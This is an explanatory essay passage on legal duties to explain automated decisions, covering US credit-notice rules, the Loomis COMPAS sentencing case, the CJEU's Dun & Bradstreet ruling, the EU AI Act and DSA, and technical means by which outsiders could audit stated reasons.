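The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even when a black box made them hard to identify. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I* describes the second, from 2023. It said lenders could not tick a reason on the CFPB's sample form unless it was the real one. They also had to disclose the real reason even if it would surprise or anger the applicant, which was increasingly likely because some models used data with no obvious connection to anyone's finances.

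Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew together. According to *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), an article by the US law firm Venable, the agency wanted to return to formal rulemaking and rely less on guidance that some companies may have felt obliged to follow despite disclaimers.

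The withdrawal left the duty itself in place. In August 2026, the official comments on Regulation B still required accurate reasons based on the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models. So a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone still seems to be breaking the rules. But applicants have lost the clearest official statement of this, and a lender may now find it easier to argue that a rough approximation of its model is accurate enough.

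The CFPB has since changed Regulation B as well. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main amendments, in effect since 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One removes all references to disparate impact, the theory that a lender can discriminate illegally by using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others.

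That amendment still affects what the reasons can achieve, because applicants keep their individual lists but statistical evidence of discrimination has less legal support. Wachter and colleagues noted that statistics across many people are generally better than individual explanations at revealing discrimination. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

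Some states require more. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a Colorado law passed in May 2026 for automated systems that materially influence important decisions. Companies must provide further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can ask to see and correct the data used, and to have a person reconsider the decision where commercially reasonable. A lender can rely on its federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

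### What Eric Loomis could not inspect

The best-known American case on secret models concerns the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all of which put him at high risk of reoffending.

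The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis could see his scores but could not check whether they were right. His expert witness pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

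The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could dispute the scores by pointing to other evidence. He could also check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers about his record in his report, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis and the sentencing judge had seen the same copy of the assessment.

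In Creel's terms, the court accepted some run transparency in place of functional transparency. Loomis could check whether COMPAS had the right number of arrests, but not whether 12 arrests raised his score by one point or five. If Northpointe had given arrests too much weight, the mistake would have affected every defendant with a long record, and none could have found it by checking their answers.

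The secrecy also left the two sides disputing how COMPAS used sex. Loomis, who objected to its use, believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared each person's result with those of other people of the same sex. The court did not establish who was right. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

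The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, nor may they treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Any report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the company keeps its weights secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It must also warn that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

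The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that all seven judges agreed on the result, though two wrote separate opinions. In her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson added that a judge who considers such scores must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That record would help a defendant understand the judge's reasoning, but it would not explain the score.

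A warning that the weights are secret does not tell a judge how far to discount a score, and a defendant has a strong interest in checking any score that affects the sentence. The sentencing judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis, but the scores did not help decide his sentence either. The court reasoned that judges need as much information as possible. That is reasonable for information they can evaluate, but much less convincing for a number whose calculation neither side could examine. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

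### The Austrian phone contract

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led to a stronger right to an explanation in the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone company refused the contract to a woman known in court as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people subject to such automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

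The agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her more. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in 2019, but still provided nothing more. The city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had already done enough. CK challenged their decision before a Vienna court, which asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

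The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a woman whose credit an agency had assessed automatically could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The complexity of a model does not excuse its owner from explaining it. If the agency's real assessment of her differed from the one it had disclosed, it also had to explain the difference.

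Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The judges reasoned that people need the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has to be concise and intelligible. A printout of every weight in Burrell's spam filter would not meet this requirement.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations are suitable for these legal purposes, because they can leave the rest of a model undetermined. CK would still learn more than US law requires, since a US notice need only list "length of residence", while the answer the European judges had in mind would tell her how much longer she would need to have lived at her address.

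The judges also ruled that a company cannot refuse to give an explanation just because it thinks doing so would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled out applying an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because a country cannot decide the outcome of this balancing in advance.

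The main difference from Loomis's case is who decides what stays secret. Northpointe made that decision itself, and the Wisconsin judges worked with what it had chosen to reveal. Under the European ruling, a judge or regulator sees the material and then decides. CK may still never see it, because the authority can conclude that the company's interest outweighs hers. Her case also took several years of legal proceedings to get this far, which few people would go through over a phone contract.

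### Decisions that people make with a model's help

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an employee has the final say. These systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She can use Article 86 only where other EU law does not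 already give her this right.

"Main elements" probably means another short list. It is unclear whether a lender, for instance, could comply by naming the top features by SHAP value or would have to state what would have changed the result. Courts will probably have to decide this, as they did with "meaningful information".

The date from which the right applies has also become less clear. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those duties, so it can be read as already in force. But a lender could argue that its system does not count as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. An applicant would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

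### The main parameters of a feed

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms that recommend content to set out the main parameters of their systems in their terms and conditions. These include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. An earlier EU regulation, from 2019, created a similar duty towards businesses that sell through platforms, but it did not require platforms to reveal their algorithms or anything that would let people manipulate search results to consumers' harm.

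Such a list describes the system as a whole, so it does not explain why one person saw one post. It can also be accurate but uninformative. For example, "We show posts that you are likely to find interesting" names the criterion but does not explain how the platform predicts interest, which is the hard part. Critics have objected that these duties do not match how recommendation systems work.

Publishing the code helps less than it might seem. In 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chose posts for its users. The program estimated the probability that a user would react to a post in various ways, such as liking or replying to it. It multiplied each probability by a fixed number, added the results and ranked the posts by their totals.

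Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. Anyone who reads the formula can see that the system favours posts that provoke replies.

The formula does not show why the system gave the second post a 4% chance of a reply. A neural network calculated that number using its trained weights, and the company published neither the weights nor the training data, citing users' safety and privacy. Without them, outsiders could not run the system as it ran for real users, or find out whether the network had learned that angry posts get more replies.

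### How outsiders could check a list

A provider can give a plausible list of criteria that hides the deciding factor, so a legal duty to give the real reasons is much more useful if someone outside the company can check the stated reasons.

The expert whom the Vienna court appointed in CK's case said that such a check would require the agency to disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. CK could then calculate her own score. The expert also wanted the scores that the same formula had produced over the six months before and after hers.

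The other scores matter because a dishonest company could invent a formula that fits one person's score. If the formula is a weighted sum of four factors plus a constant, infinitely many combinations of its five unknown numbers would give CK's score. Five people with sufficiently different data would determine all five numbers, and each further person's score would be a test of the formula. Those people have a right to privacy, so under the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, their data would go to the court or regulator, which would decide what CK could see.

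Complex models have too many weights for anyone to work out this way, so an outsider would need to run the model. Checking a counterfactual takes only two runs, one with the applicant's real data and one with the stated change. If an auditor checked the explanations in 300 randomly chosen letters and found them all correct, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the lender's letters were wrong. The auditor would have to choose the letters, because a lender could otherwise submit only the ones it knew to be right.

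A vague reason is harder to check. To establish that length of residence was a principal reason, an auditor would need to know the average points of other applicants and which group the lender used for comparison. Written principles for a chatbot are even harder to check, because no one can calculate whether a reply was "fair".

The auditor also needs to know that the model under test is the one that made the decisions. The lender could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model in advance. This is a short string of characters calculated from the model's file, and changing even one weight changes the string. In a dispute, a court could recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matched the published one.

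The lender could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The lender could prove that the model with the published fingerprint refuses the applicant but approves her once the missed payment is removed. She could then rely on the counterfactual without seeing the model's weights. Such proofs require a lot of computation for large networks, and they cannot show that the lender entered the right data or that its rule is justified.

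Giving a trusted person full access is technically simpler, and the legal means for it largely exist. Data protection authorities in the EU can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. In lawsuits over trade secrets, EU courts can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and publish a version of the judgment with the secrets removed. American courts can order disclosure too. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court ordered Cybergenetics, which makes DNA analysis software, to disclose its code to the defence because the company's interest in secrecy did not override the defendant's rights.

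Full access is most important when an auditor suspects that a company has hidden something, because running a model on a limited number of cases can miss a factor that matters only in rare combinations. Even with full access, the auditor still has to understand the model. An accountant could understand a scorecard in an afternoon, but an expert with every weight of a large neural network would face all the difficulties described in earlier sections.

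Lenders could also let applicants run some tests themselves, for instance on a web page where a refused applicant changes one entry at a time. This would help her most, but also make the model easier to copy. If the page showed exact scores, a rival could reconstruct a weighted sum of 20 features from 21 well-chosen applications. The lender could reduce that risk by showing only the decision and limiting each applicant to a few changes to her own file. She could still test every reason in her letter that depends on an entry she can change.
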